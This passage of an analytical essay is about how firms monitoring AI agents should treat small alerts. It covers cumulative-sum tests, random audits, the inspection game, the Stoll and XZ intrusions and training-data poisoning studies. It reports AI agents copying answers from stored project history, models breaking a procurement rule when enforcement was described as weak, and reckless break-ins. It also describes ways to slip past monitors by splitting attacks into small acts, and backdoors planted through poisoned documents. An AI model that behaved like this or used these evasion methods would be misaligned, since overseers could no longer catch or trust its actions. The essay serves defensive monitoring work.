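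The possibility of clumsiness matters more for AI systems, which may misbehave without any plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Failures that come mostly from variance resemble industrial accidents. An agent failing this way might send $40 to the wrong account once and never again, and reasoning about what a thief wants would not predict the amount.

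The break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026 partly fit this description. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the company was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5. Break-ins are not small acts, so these cases are not evidence of how large AI misconduct usually is. But they suggest that an attack profile based on a careful, calculating adversary would miss some serious misconduct.

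The argument from attacker choice also does not cover clumsy misconduct, because an agent without a plan will not adjust its acts to suit the monitor. The firm needs records of how agents go wrong by accident to judge whether a small act is likely to be such a mistake. The old record of thefts and a theory of clever thieves cannot replace those records.

### Where the argument fails

If attackers don't adapt, the original discount is still valid. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, sensitivity is zero, and past data predict future data in the ordinary way. Some thieves surely don't adapt, such as a person who steals once from a firm whose monitor he has never heard of. Records of fraud and computer intrusion offer some evidence of how many attackers do keep their acts small.

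The argument also fails if small acts cannot add up. Suppose the firm suffers 10 thefts in 100 days, and fear of detection reduces each from $2,000 to $40. If the thieves cannot repeat them, total losses fall from $20,000 to $400, so the firm benefits from thieves learning its rule. A firm can keep small thefts from adding up, for example by limiting the total its agent may send to new payees each month. The limit has to cover all new payees together, because a thief could get around per-account limits by opening more accounts.

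Splitting a theft may also cost more than it gains. If a thief pays $200 to set up one account and receives 1,000 payments of $40, he clears $39,800. If every payment needs a new account, he loses $160 each time and has no reason to split the theft. Raising the cost of splitting may therefore protect the firm better than adjusting how its monitor treats small amounts. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, note that earlier research found no way to prevent gaming through classifier design alone.

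Even if attackers adapt and small thefts add up, every small alert doesn't necessarily deserve a full review. The expected loss of $72 is for one alert considered by itself. The expected loss for each payment in a series is based on the same $40,000, so adding these losses across many alerts would count that money many times.

Suppose a thief runs one series of 1,000 payments every year, far more theft than the example has assumed so far. The monitor would flag about 800 of those payments, along with some 14,600 honest payments under $50. At $5 each, reviewing all 15,400 alerts would cost $77,000 and save at most $40,000. But the firm can stop the rest of the series by recognising just one of the 800, so it can spend much less by adding up the small alerts or auditing a random sample.

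## A third view: keep small alerts, add them up and check a sample

Under the third view, the $40 alert isn't worth a review by itself, but the firm would keep it on record and call in a reviewer when the total of similar alerts became hard to explain by chance. The firm would also review a few small alerts picked at random, so that even the smallest theft could be discovered.

### Wald's test and Page's cumulative sum

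Adding up alerts uses the same likelihood ratios as judging a single alert. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and makes it easy to keep a running total that rises with evidence of an attack and falls with evidence of innocence.

The statistician Abraham Wald built a test on this total while working on industrial quality control, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester sets an upper and a lower line, then adds the log likelihood ratio of each new observation to the total. The tester concludes that something is wrong if the total crosses the upper line, concludes that all is well if it crosses the lower one, and otherwise continues the test. For an acceptable false alarm probability α and miss probability β, the lines lie at roughly ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Accepting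 1% false alarms and 10% misses puts them at 4.5 and −2.3.

At the firm, consider flagged payments under $50 to accounts that appear on no invoice. Suppose there are normally 2 a day on average, and 4 a day while a thief is active. If the payments occur independently of one another, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of *x* is 2^*x* × e^−2 times as probable with a thief as without one. The logarithm of that ratio is

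*x* ln 2 − 2

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a day with two such payments lowers the total by 0.61 and a day with four raises it by 0.77. With the lines above, Wald's test would take about five days on average to detect the thief and just under four to clear an honest agent.

But Wald's test decides only once whether an agent is stealing, and an agent that is honest this month may start stealing next year. Leaving the total running doesn't solve this, because a year of honest payments would bring it down to about −224. If the agent then started stealing, the total would take about 290 days to climb back to zero.

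E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, removed this problem in 1954 by never letting the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, S + log likelihood ratio)

The defender raises the alarm when S reaches a chosen line. This is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and it is the standard cumulative test, a statistical rule that adds up weak evidence over time. Here it is at the firm with the line at 7 and a thief who starts on day 4:

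| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged small payments | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.6 |

No day in the table looks alarming on its own. Even with no thief, the firm would see six or more of these payments on about one day in 60. The total still crosses the line of 7 on the ninth day of the thefts. This is typical, because the total rises by an average of 0.77 a day and so takes about nine days to reach 7.

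False alarms are rare. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a survey of such methods, that the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the height of the line. With the line at 7, that minimum is about 1,100 days, or three years. The guarantee requires an accurate model of honest payments but not of theft, so a wrong guess about the thief may delay the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds. Discounting has no such protection, because a wrong guess about the size of thefts directly affects the decision to drop an alert.

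A firm could instead set a limit on each day's count and ignore earlier days. A limit of eight would produce a false alarm about every 900 days, slightly more often than the CUSUM's guarantee allows, and would take about 20 days to catch the same thief. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weakness of such limits to the information they discard. In one of the paper's simulations, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to notice in a plot. The CUSUM raises an alarm 60 readings later. With the alarm line halved, it would have caught the change sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

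Page's rule began as a practical device. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as the permitted false alarms become rarer, no rule can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay than Page's. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts the history of this result. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the CUSUM to false statements by language models, explains that the delay is unavoidable because keeping false alarms rare requires a certain amount of evidence, and each observation provides only a limited amount.

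The thief has taken about $900 when the alarm goes off. The monitor flags 80% of thefts, so two extra alerts a day mean 2.5 thefts a day, worth $100. At that pace, he would have needed 400 days to take the $40,000 in the earlier example of 1,000 payments. To find him, reviewers check the 37 alerts raised since the total last rose above zero, which costs $185. About half of those alerts are thefts, compared with 1 in 1,250 flagged payments in the original example.

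### Thefts too slow for the test

A thief who steals more slowly could escape this test. If the average rises only to 2.2 flagged payments a day, the total changes by 2.2 × 0.69 − 2, or about −0.48, on an average day. The total therefore tends to fall back to zero, and an alarm requires a run of unusually busy days, which could take years to occur. The total tends to rise only if the average exceeds about 2.9 flagged payments a day.

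The firm can run another CUSUM tuned to a smaller rise, but weak evidence accumulates slowly even in a well-tuned test. Each row below uses a test designed for exactly that rise, with the line still at 7:

| Flagged small payments a day during the thefts | Stolen per day | Average days to alarm | Stolen before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $100 | 9 | $900 |
| 3 | $50 | 32 | $1,600 |
| 2.2 | $10 | 720 | $7,200 |

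The slower thief takes more in total. For small rises, halving the pace makes detection take about four times as long, so the thief ends up with about twice as much. This seriously limits the claim that adding up small alerts removes the advantage of stealing small amounts. Adding them up does sharply reduce how fast anyone can steal, and the firm may be able to tolerate losing $10 a day, but an attacker who wants something other than money might need only a few acts to get it.

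The last row is also optimistic because it assumes the firm knows the normal average is exactly 2. Measuring the average to within 0.1 takes about 200 days of honest payments. A firm whose business grows by 10% would also see the same rise from 2 to 2.2 with no theft. If the firm keeps updating the average to allow for growth, it gradually starts to count a slow thief's payments as normal.

### Which acts to add together

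How quickly a cumulative test catches a theft depends on which alerts it adds together. Suppose a larger firm has ten agents, each with a normal count of 2 flagged payments a day, and a thief spreads his thefts evenly among them, adding two flagged payments a day in total. Each agent's count rises only to 2.2, so ten separate tests would take around two years to catch him. The combined count rises from 20 to 22, and a test tuned to that change catches it in about 72 days.

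Grouping by recipient detects the theft much faster if the money goes to one account. Suppose an unlisted account normally receives a flagged payment once every 100 days, and this one now receives two a day. Its total rises by more than 8 a day on average, so the alarm comes within about two days, even if the firm tracks 1,000 accounts and raises the alarm threshold to 14 to compensate. The thief can avoid this by using a new account for each payment, but at $200 an account he would lose money, so grouping by recipient helps even when he knows about it. Money-laundering rules that total a customer's cash transactions and cumulative tests for slow password guessing also depend on choosing what to add up.

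Every additional test adds false alarms, so the firm has to raise the line. A hundred independent tests with lines at 7 could together produce a false alarm every 11 days. Raising each line by ln 100, or about 4.6, restores the original guarantee of 1,100 days. The time needed to detect a rise from 2 to 4 payments a day increases modestly, from 9 days to 15.

Halme and Koivunen describe combining evidence another way, by running a CUSUM for each stream of data and raising the alarm when the sum of the totals is high enough. This works well even if the change doesn't reach every stream at the same time, as when an attacker moves from one agent to the next. They also compared six methods on 100 simulated streams. Methods designed for a change in only a few streams were fastest when few streams changed, but lost their advantage as more did. A defender who doesn't know how widely an attacker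 will spread his acts therefore has good reason to run several groupings at once.

Adding up alerts can also make results worse, because false alarms are often not independent. The monitor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* uses a crude cumulative rule that flags a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. On the test runs, counting suspicious verdicts added eight detections and one false alarm. On a separate validation set, it added two detections and five false alarms, because some harmless runs repeatedly received suspicious verdicts.

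Those harmless runs are like the alerts from the customer whose "drop table" set one off with every sale. If the firm's software can't read a supplier's invoices, every payment to that supplier would be flagged, and 13 in one day would be enough to set off the CUSUM from zero. Once reviewers have explained the pattern, the firm should compare that supplier with its own history. If the firm excluded the supplier from the count instead, thefts could be hidden among the payments to it.

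### A simple threshold on a cumulative score

A formal cumulative test is not always necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) compares sequential tests with a much simpler monitor. A separate model scores a language model's output at each step, and the simple monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers used labelled examples to choose a threshold that would keep false alarms within a set limit. The sequential tests used the same scores, but estimated at each step how much better the whole series of scores fitted an unsafe output than a safe one.

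On mathematics problems, the simple monitor was competitive and flagged wrong answers about halfway through, much earlier than the sequential tests. One sequential test detected more wrong answers at strict false alarm limits, but it exceeded those limits on one model. On harmful conversations, a sequential test caught the most in a set of attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, while the simple thresholds caught the most in another set, which was scored by a model trained for that type of data.

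Detection depended more on the quality of the score than on the rule applied to it. It was close to 100% with the purpose-trained scorer, but below 80% on the other set, which used a general-purpose safety model. When the researchers replaced the external scorer on the mathematics problems with the language model's own confidence, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm limit of about 30%.

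This is some evidence against building elaborate tests for their own sake, but weak evidence against adding up small alerts. The scoring model read everything up to the current step, so each score already reflected earlier evidence. Each test also covered a single answer or conversation, while the $40 payments are scattered over weeks. A firm could apply the same approach by giving a model an account's full history and setting a threshold on its score. It would still have to decide which payments belong in that history, and a model that rates small thefts as implausible might give a long series of them a low score. The CUSUM avoids that risk because its arithmetic is fixed in advance.

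### The inspection game

A random audit is a full review of an alert or act picked by chance, however important it looks. Economists and mathematicians study random audits with the inspection game, a model of someone who is tempted to break a rule and an inspector who would rather avoid the effort of checking. Each one's best choice depends on what the other does. If the inspector always checks, nobody breaks the rule and the checks are wasted. If the inspector then stops checking, the other person has a reason to break the rule again. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.

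The audit rate that deters theft follows from the thief's side of this calculation. Let *q* be the chance that a given theft is audited. If it is not, the thief keeps the gain. If it is, he loses the gain and pays a penalty. His average result is

(1 − *q*) × gain − *q* × penalty

This is zero when

*q* = gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

For a $40 gain and a $4,000 penalty, *q* is 40 ÷ 4,040, or about 1%. Above that rate, a thief who cares only about his average result is better off not stealing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses a version in which the offender keeps the gain even when caught, so the rate is gain ÷ penalty, or exactly 1% here.

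Under the formula, small acts can get less attention, but they must get some. With the same penalty, deterring a $2,000 theft would require auditing a third of such payments. For small thefts, the firm can reach a 1% rate by using one of its 20 daily reviews on an alert drawn at random from the 80 it would otherwise dismiss. Each of those alerts then has a 1.25% chance of an audit, and because the monitor flags 80% of thefts, a small theft has a 1% chance overall. Thefts that trigger no alert would still have no chance of an audit, so the firm should also audit some unflagged payments. Auditing 1% of them would take about 100 reviews a day, five times what the firm can do.

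The random part matters because the attacker can't influence it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a model reports what influenced its answer and an auditor checks some of the reports. It simulated 600 cases with a model that always chose its best option. When the audit rate depended on the report, the model suppressed information in 26% to 40% of cases, depending on the scoring rule. Adding a minimum audit rate of 10% that did not depend on the report made truthful reporting the best option in 98% of cases. At the firm, the size of the attack plays the role of the report, since the attacker chooses it and the review depends on it.

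Audits lose their effect if the firm stops them when they find nothing. In the inspection game's stable outcome, how often the offender offends depends on what the inspector gains and loses by checking, not on the size of the penalty. A heavier penalty mainly lets the inspector check less. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this to training language models. They note that stronger penalties can weaken the incentive to audit, because an auditor facing mostly good behaviour uses resources and finds little besides false alarms.

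An inspector can avoid this by committing to a plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random plan, the opponent obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This condition suggests that the firm should wait until each day is over to choose what to audit, because an agent that could tell the day's only audit had already happened could safely steal for the rest of the day.

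### Many small acts, many chances of an audit

Splitting a theft into small payments makes each one less conspicuous but gives random audits more chances to find it. At a 1% audit rate, a thief who steals $40,000 in one payment has a 99% chance of avoiding a random audit, though a payment that large would probably attract attention anyway. If he splits it into 1,000 payments of $40, his chance of avoiding an audit on all of them falls to 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance that reviewers have audited at least one passes 50% at the 69th payment.

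The audit also catches slow thefts that a cumulative test handles badly. The thief gets through 100 payments on average before an audit finds one, so he takes about $4,000 whether he makes ten payments a day or one a month. The CUSUM does better against a thief who takes $100 a day, stopping him at about $900, but the tuned CUSUM stops one who takes $10 a day only at about $7,200, which is worse than the audit. Neither is likely to catch a thief who steals $40 once, but then the firm has lost only $40, unless the payment was a trial or the visible part of a larger theft.

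Besides catching thieves, auditing a random sample of dismissed alerts lets the firm estimate how many were real. It can then check figures such as the 2% of thefts under $50 against data not distorted by its own rule for dismissing alerts.

How much the firm learns depends on the number of audits. If 300 random audits find no theft, 1% of the dismissed alerts could still be thefts. If 1% were thefts, the chance of 300 clean audits would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Under the statistical rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n* after *n* clean checks, at 95% confidence. The firm dismisses 80 alerts a day, or 29,200 a year, so up to about 290 of them could be thefts.

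At one audit a day, the firm needs most of a year to learn even that much. It would need 3,750 clean audits, or more than ten years, to confirm that no more than 1 dismissed alert in 1,250 is a theft. A sample of 300 can still reveal a large series of thefts. If a thief's 1,000 payments added 800 alerts to the year's dismissals, about 2.7% of the dismissed alerts would be thefts, and 300 audits would find eight on average.

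### Whether audits can deter an AI agent

The 1% figure does not apply directly to an AI agent, because a human thief may fear losing $4,000 but an agent has no money of its own to lose. The closest equivalent is that the operator might shut the agent down, restrict its access or retrain it. That could deter an agent with long-term goals that discovery would ruin, since the penalty might far outweigh anything it gained from one small act. It would not deter an agent that makes erratic mistakes without a plan.

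Penalties can still shape behaviour during training, whether or not a model thinks about them. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only for a training signal that makes a behaviour more probable. In their model, the audit rate that balances the incentives is the reward for misbehaving divided by the difference between the rewards for good and bad behaviour, much as in the inspection game. They found that the two sides do not settle at that balance on their own, so their method keeps adjusting the rewards. Training a small, seven-billion-parameter model this way, alongside an auditing model, cut its programming hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. This is good evidence that audits can help as part of training, but weaker evidence that they help with a finished agent, whose weights no longer change when an audit catches it.

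Once an agent is trained, audits would have to deter it through the information it has about them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* also tested real language models. The models almost always chose the best option when the researchers listed the expected payoff of each one. They reported truthfully much less often when they had only a description of the audit policy and had to work out the consequences themselves, even under the policy that rewarded truthful reporting. A well-designed audit rate may fail to deter an agent that doesn't work out those consequences.

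Telling an agent about audits can make it less likely to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models choose a supplier of toner cartridges for a simulated company. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of those cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was stated as a plain requirement, ten models complied every time and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials. The researchers then added that the rule was enforced by random audit, that being flagged was unlikely, and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance stayed at 100% in five models and fell in the other seven, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which dropped from 100% to 34%.

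Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where a fine for collecting children late led to more late collections because parents treated it as a price. The inspection game also predicts the result. A company that keeps a $2,400 saving and risks a $2,400 fine is deterred only if an audit is certain, so the models that switched suppliers chose the option with the higher expected profit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger audits would fail, but it does suggest that an operator should state the prohibition plainly and avoid advertising weak enforcement. The agents broke the rule to save their employer money, and an agent pursuing its own aims might respond differently.

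The case for random audits is safer if it doesn't rely on deterrence. An audit can find thefts just as well when the agent isn't deterred, and one confirmed theft may lead the firm to examine everything else that agent did, along with other agents running on the same model.

### What the reviewer can recognise

All of these figures assume that auditing a theft always reveals it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) instead assumes that an inspector catches an inspected offender only with some probability. The audit rate needed for deterrence is then the earlier figure divided by that probability. If the firm's reviewers recognise half of the small thefts they examine, the rate doubles to 2%, and a thief takes about $8,000 on average before an audit exposes him. The rule of three also gives a weaker bound, since 300 clean audits would then be compatible with a theft rate of about 2%. If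 reviewers never recognise a certain kind of theft, no number of audits will deter or reveal it.

Reviewers who share the monitor's assumptions could easily have such a blind spot. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes AI agents in a programming test that copied the correct answer from the project's stored history instead of solving the problem. The researchers showed one of these acts to Claude Opus 4.6, which judged it a routine step in an investigation and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. An audit by that model would have recorded the act as clean. A random audit therefore needs a reviewer who investigates where the money went and why, instead of asking again whether the alert looks plausible.

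Zhong and colleagues also measured how much effort random review takes. In one set of runs, where 1.1% of the actions were clear misbehaviour, a person checking actions at random would reach the first bad one after 91 on average. With their tool, which groups similar actions and directs reviewers to those that are unusually common in one set of runs compared with another, it took about four. The saving depends on having a suitable comparison, and shrinks if the misbehaviour is equally common in both sets or occurs in only a few runs. A defender could spend most of the audit budget on guided searches and the rest on alerts picked at random, because an attacker can't avoid random selection by making his actions resemble everyone else's.

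## Does a small trace mean a small attack?

A small visible act can be part of a larger attack, but the case for discounting depends on it being the whole harm. Two famous computer intrusions were discovered through traces about as slight as the $40 payment. Recent experiments on language models also show that a very small act can sometimes do disproportionate damage by itself.

### The 75-cent discrepancy at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory

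In August 1986, the accounts for shared computer time at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory were off by 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer on the computer staff, traced the error to an unauthorized user who had not paid for about nine seconds of computer time, according to an interview with him that Slick (2019) reproduces in *Process accounting*.

In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll (1988) explains that somebody had added an account with no billing address, so the accounting program could not balance its books. Soon afterwards, the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone from Stoll's laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers. The staff deleted the account and could easily have stopped investigating. Then they detected someone acting as a system manager and trying to alter the accounting records, so they attached printers to the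 incoming lines and recorded everything the intruder typed.

The laboratory had good reasons to drop the matter, since the loss was under a dollar and it did no classified research. Its staff had thought standard security was enough because nobody would be interested in them. They assumed the intruder was a student prankster from nearby Berkeley, which made later clues hard to interpret. For example, they were baffled when he sometimes chose German passwords. Police agencies showed little interest until someone could put a figure on the loss.

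The intruder mainly used the laboratory as a route to other computers. Over the next ten months, the staff watched him attack about 450 of them, mostly at military and defense contractor sites, and get into more than 30. He searched their files for words such as "nuclear". Before the staff detected him, he had entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment and could have severely injured a patient. To keep him connected long enough to trace, the staff planted fake files about missile defense. He spent more than an hour reading them while technicians traced the call to Germany.

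The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reported the arrests of three hackers accused of selling military passwords and codes to the Soviets. The intruder was Markus Hess. He and two associates had sold their material to the KGB for $54,000, which is 72,000 times the 75-cent discrepancy that exposed him.

Stoll told the newspaper that he would have thought nothing of a $1,000 error, because he finds little problems the most fascinating. That is almost the reverse of discounting, but it reflects temperament more than argument. A better reason to take the 75 cents seriously is that the books should have balanced exactly, so any discrepancy was evidence that something was wrong. Its size depended on how much computer time Hess had used, which had little to do with what he was looking for.

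Most of Hess's other targets did not react. Only five, or 1–2%, contacted the laboratory after detecting an attempted break-in. Several military bases had noticed intruders coming in by telephone but had not bothered to trace them. Stoll concludes that system managers were not watching for intruders, so many of them probably never saw an alert that they could have dismissed.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

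In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered that XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, contained a backdoor, or hidden way in. The backdoor affected SSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

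Freund was measuring software performance and wanted the machine to be quiet, but he noticed that login attempts that failed immediately were using a surprising amount of processor time. He gave this account in a comment posted as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, to correct the common story that he had noticed his logins slowing by half a second. He traced the activity to part of XZ Utils, then remembered an odd error from an automated test a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

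Other people had already seen that error. Richard Jones (2024), who works for the software company Red Hat, recounted what happened at Fedora, a version of Linux that the company sponsors. After Fedora adopted the new XZ release, a memory-checking tool began to report a fault. The Fedora team told Jia Tan, the XZ maintainer who had been pressing them to update, and turned off the feature that seemed responsible, which happened to disable the backdoor. Then a new XZ release fixed the fault, and the team turned the feature back on in the next version of Fedora. Whoever used the name Jia Tan had published the malicious releases, so the team had reported the symptom to the apparent attacker and accepted the attacker's fix.

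The Fedora team investigated the fault despite its small size, found a plausible technical cause and closed the case. Jones thinks that even days spent inspecting the release would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because the attacker had hidden it so well. Escalating a small alert therefore helps only if the reviewer can recognise its real cause.

The backdoor could have done enormous harm. Security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that anyone with the attacker's key could have run any code on an affected machine. He calls the excess processing "easily overlooked, and even more easily ignored." His *XZ Utils Backdoor* puts the discovery weeks before the software would have entered Debian and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux. Security experts in Insurance Journal's *Why Near-Miss Cyberattack Put US Officials and Tech Industry on Edge*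 (2024) credit Freund with preventing a crisis. But nobody saw the attacker use the backdoor, so any figure for the loss Freund prevented would be a guess.

The half-second delay was a side effect of how the malicious code searched the computer's memory. Its length depended on how efficiently the code ran, not on how much control the code gave an attacker.

In both cases, a second small clue made the first harder to dismiss. Stoll had the message from the National Computer Security Center, and Freund remembered the test error. This somewhat supports keeping small alerts on record, since a searchable log would have been more dependable than Freund's memory. Stoll's team kept a detailed logbook, and when they reread it months later, they found clues to the intruder's origin that they had missed.

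### A backdoor from 250 documents

Hess and the XZ attacker left small traces because most of their activity was out of sight. But someone who poisons a language model may need to do very little. Poisoning means putting documents into a model's training data to change how it behaves. It can create a backdoor, which here means a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present.

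The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and larger models generally received more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

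The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016%. The share was more than 20 times as large for the 600-million-parameter model, at 0.0035%, yet that model was no easier to poison. In fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, increasing the clean data a hundredfold also made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attacker needed.

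The number of poisoned documents needed barely changes as the training set grows, so a defender who judged the danger by the poisoned share would wrongly expect larger training sets to be safer. Random audits would not help much either, though they are good at catching a thief who must make 1,000 payments to steal $40,000. If clean and poisoned documents are about the same length, the poisoner needs only 250 of the more than 150 million documents in the largest model's training data, or 1 in 620,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned.

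The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Anthropic cautioned in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also noted that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get documents into the training data at all, and less by how many they need.

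*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, tested a more harmful behavior, in which AI agents run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then gave them clean post-training. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of individual attempts. With 50,000 documents, the share of prompts fell to 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each level. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, raised the share to 20%.

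So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and the amount of poison mattered a great deal for this more harmful behavior. The backdoors were still hard to notice, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

Poisoning can also bias a model's answers without any trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred the option an attacker favored. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens raised this preference by 3 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% raised it by 18.6 points. A hundred times as much poison had about six times the effect, so the amount is at least a rough guide to the harm in this case, but a small amount does more damage than a defender would expect if the two were proportional.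 Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, especially in larger models.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the 75-cent discrepancy and the half-second delay because they led to a spy and a backdoor. This is a selection effect, since people rarely hear about an investigation that takes three days and finds only a rounding error.

Suppose defenders around the world investigate 100,000 small oddities a year, and 5 turn out to be serious attacks. Suppose also that half of the serious attacks become famous, but only one in a million of the investigations that find no serious attack does. On average, that produces 2.5 famous attacks and 0.1 famous dead ends a year. About 96% of the famous cases are serious attacks, even though only 1 in 20,000 investigations finds one.

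The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It assumes that every investigation takes three days, as long as Stoll spent looking for the cause of his discrepancy, according to the Los Angeles Times.

| Investigated oddities that are serious attacks | Famous cases that are attacks | Days of work per attack found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 3,000 |
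| 1 in 20,000 | 96% | 60,000 |

The middle column hardly changes, so a defender can't infer the rate from the proportion of famous stories that ended in an attack. The work needed to find one attack rises from just over one working year to about 240. Stoll and Freund prove that a large attack can leave a tiny trace, but the payments firm can't use their cases to estimate how many of its $40 alerts deserve three days of work.

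The selection effect also hides attacks that defenders dismissed. If Freund had not investigated, people might still consider the fault at Fedora an ordinary bug. Hess's case is unusual because the laboratory's printouts recorded attempts on hundreds of sites that never contacted it. Without those records, a survey of known intrusions would have missed nearly all of them. Famous cases could therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate how often small oddities matter.

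Defenders would get better evidence by recording every small anomaly they investigate, starting each entry before they know the outcome. Each entry should note the size of the trace, the time spent, the cause and the total harm. Unexplained cases need their own category because they may still have been attacks. Defenders also choose what to investigate partly on instinct, so the records should include a random sample of the anomalies they would otherwise ignore. Someone should also recheck closed cases later, because an intruder may wait before acting. Hess created an account on one computer and left it untouched for six months before using it.

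A single firm could not collect enough of these records. By the rule of three, it would take 60,000 investigations without a serious attack to show that the rate of such attacks was no higher than 1 in 20,000. Firms would have to pool their records, including the uneventful ones.

### When the amount is a fair guide

A small act can give an attacker far more power than its size suggests. A few hundred poisoned documents can affect a whole model, and a change to a compression program can affect every computer that installs the update. A trace can also look small because the defender sees only part of the attack. The laboratory's accounts recorded unpaid computer time, but Hess was stealing information, mostly from other organizations' computers.

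The amount of corrupted data is more informative when harm grows with it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying shares of models' training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share, so a small enough share did little harm. The exponent varied with the model's size and training time, so the damage was not simply proportional to the share. The experiment measured general quality rather than backdoors. The number of corrupted documents can therefore be a fair guide to accidental damage but a poor guide to sabotage, and a defender who knows only the number can't tell which has occurred.

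Complete records also make the amount in an alert more trustworthy. A cap on payments to new payees limits the loss behind the $40 alert only if the agent can't do anything except make payments and the ledger lists every payment.

Even without such a limit, the $40 alert is not always worth reviewing. Suppose that 1 small theft in 100 is the visible part of a $2 million breach. The average loss behind a $40 theft is then about $20,000. At the original 1-in-25,000 chance of theft, the expected loss is 80 cents, less than the $5 cost of a review. If thieves have adapted and the chance is 1 in 560, the expected loss is about $36, and the review is worthwhile if it would stop most of that loss. At the original odds, about 1 small theft in 16 would have to be part of a breach that large before the review paid for itself.

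For acts with obvious leverage, such as a change to who can approve payments, the firm doesn't need to estimate that fraction. It can rank the alert by what the change would let someone do, even if the change is a single line and no money has moved.

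## Do attackers keep attacks small? Evidence from fraud and money laundering

If attackers choose the size of their attacks, they should keep them small wherever defenders pay less attention to small ones. Financial crime is a good test of this because banks record the amount of every payment and governments publish some of the limits above which they examine payments more closely. Some investigators in this field have also made the opposite mistake of treating an amount just under a limit as a sign of guilt.

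### A million charges of $10 or less

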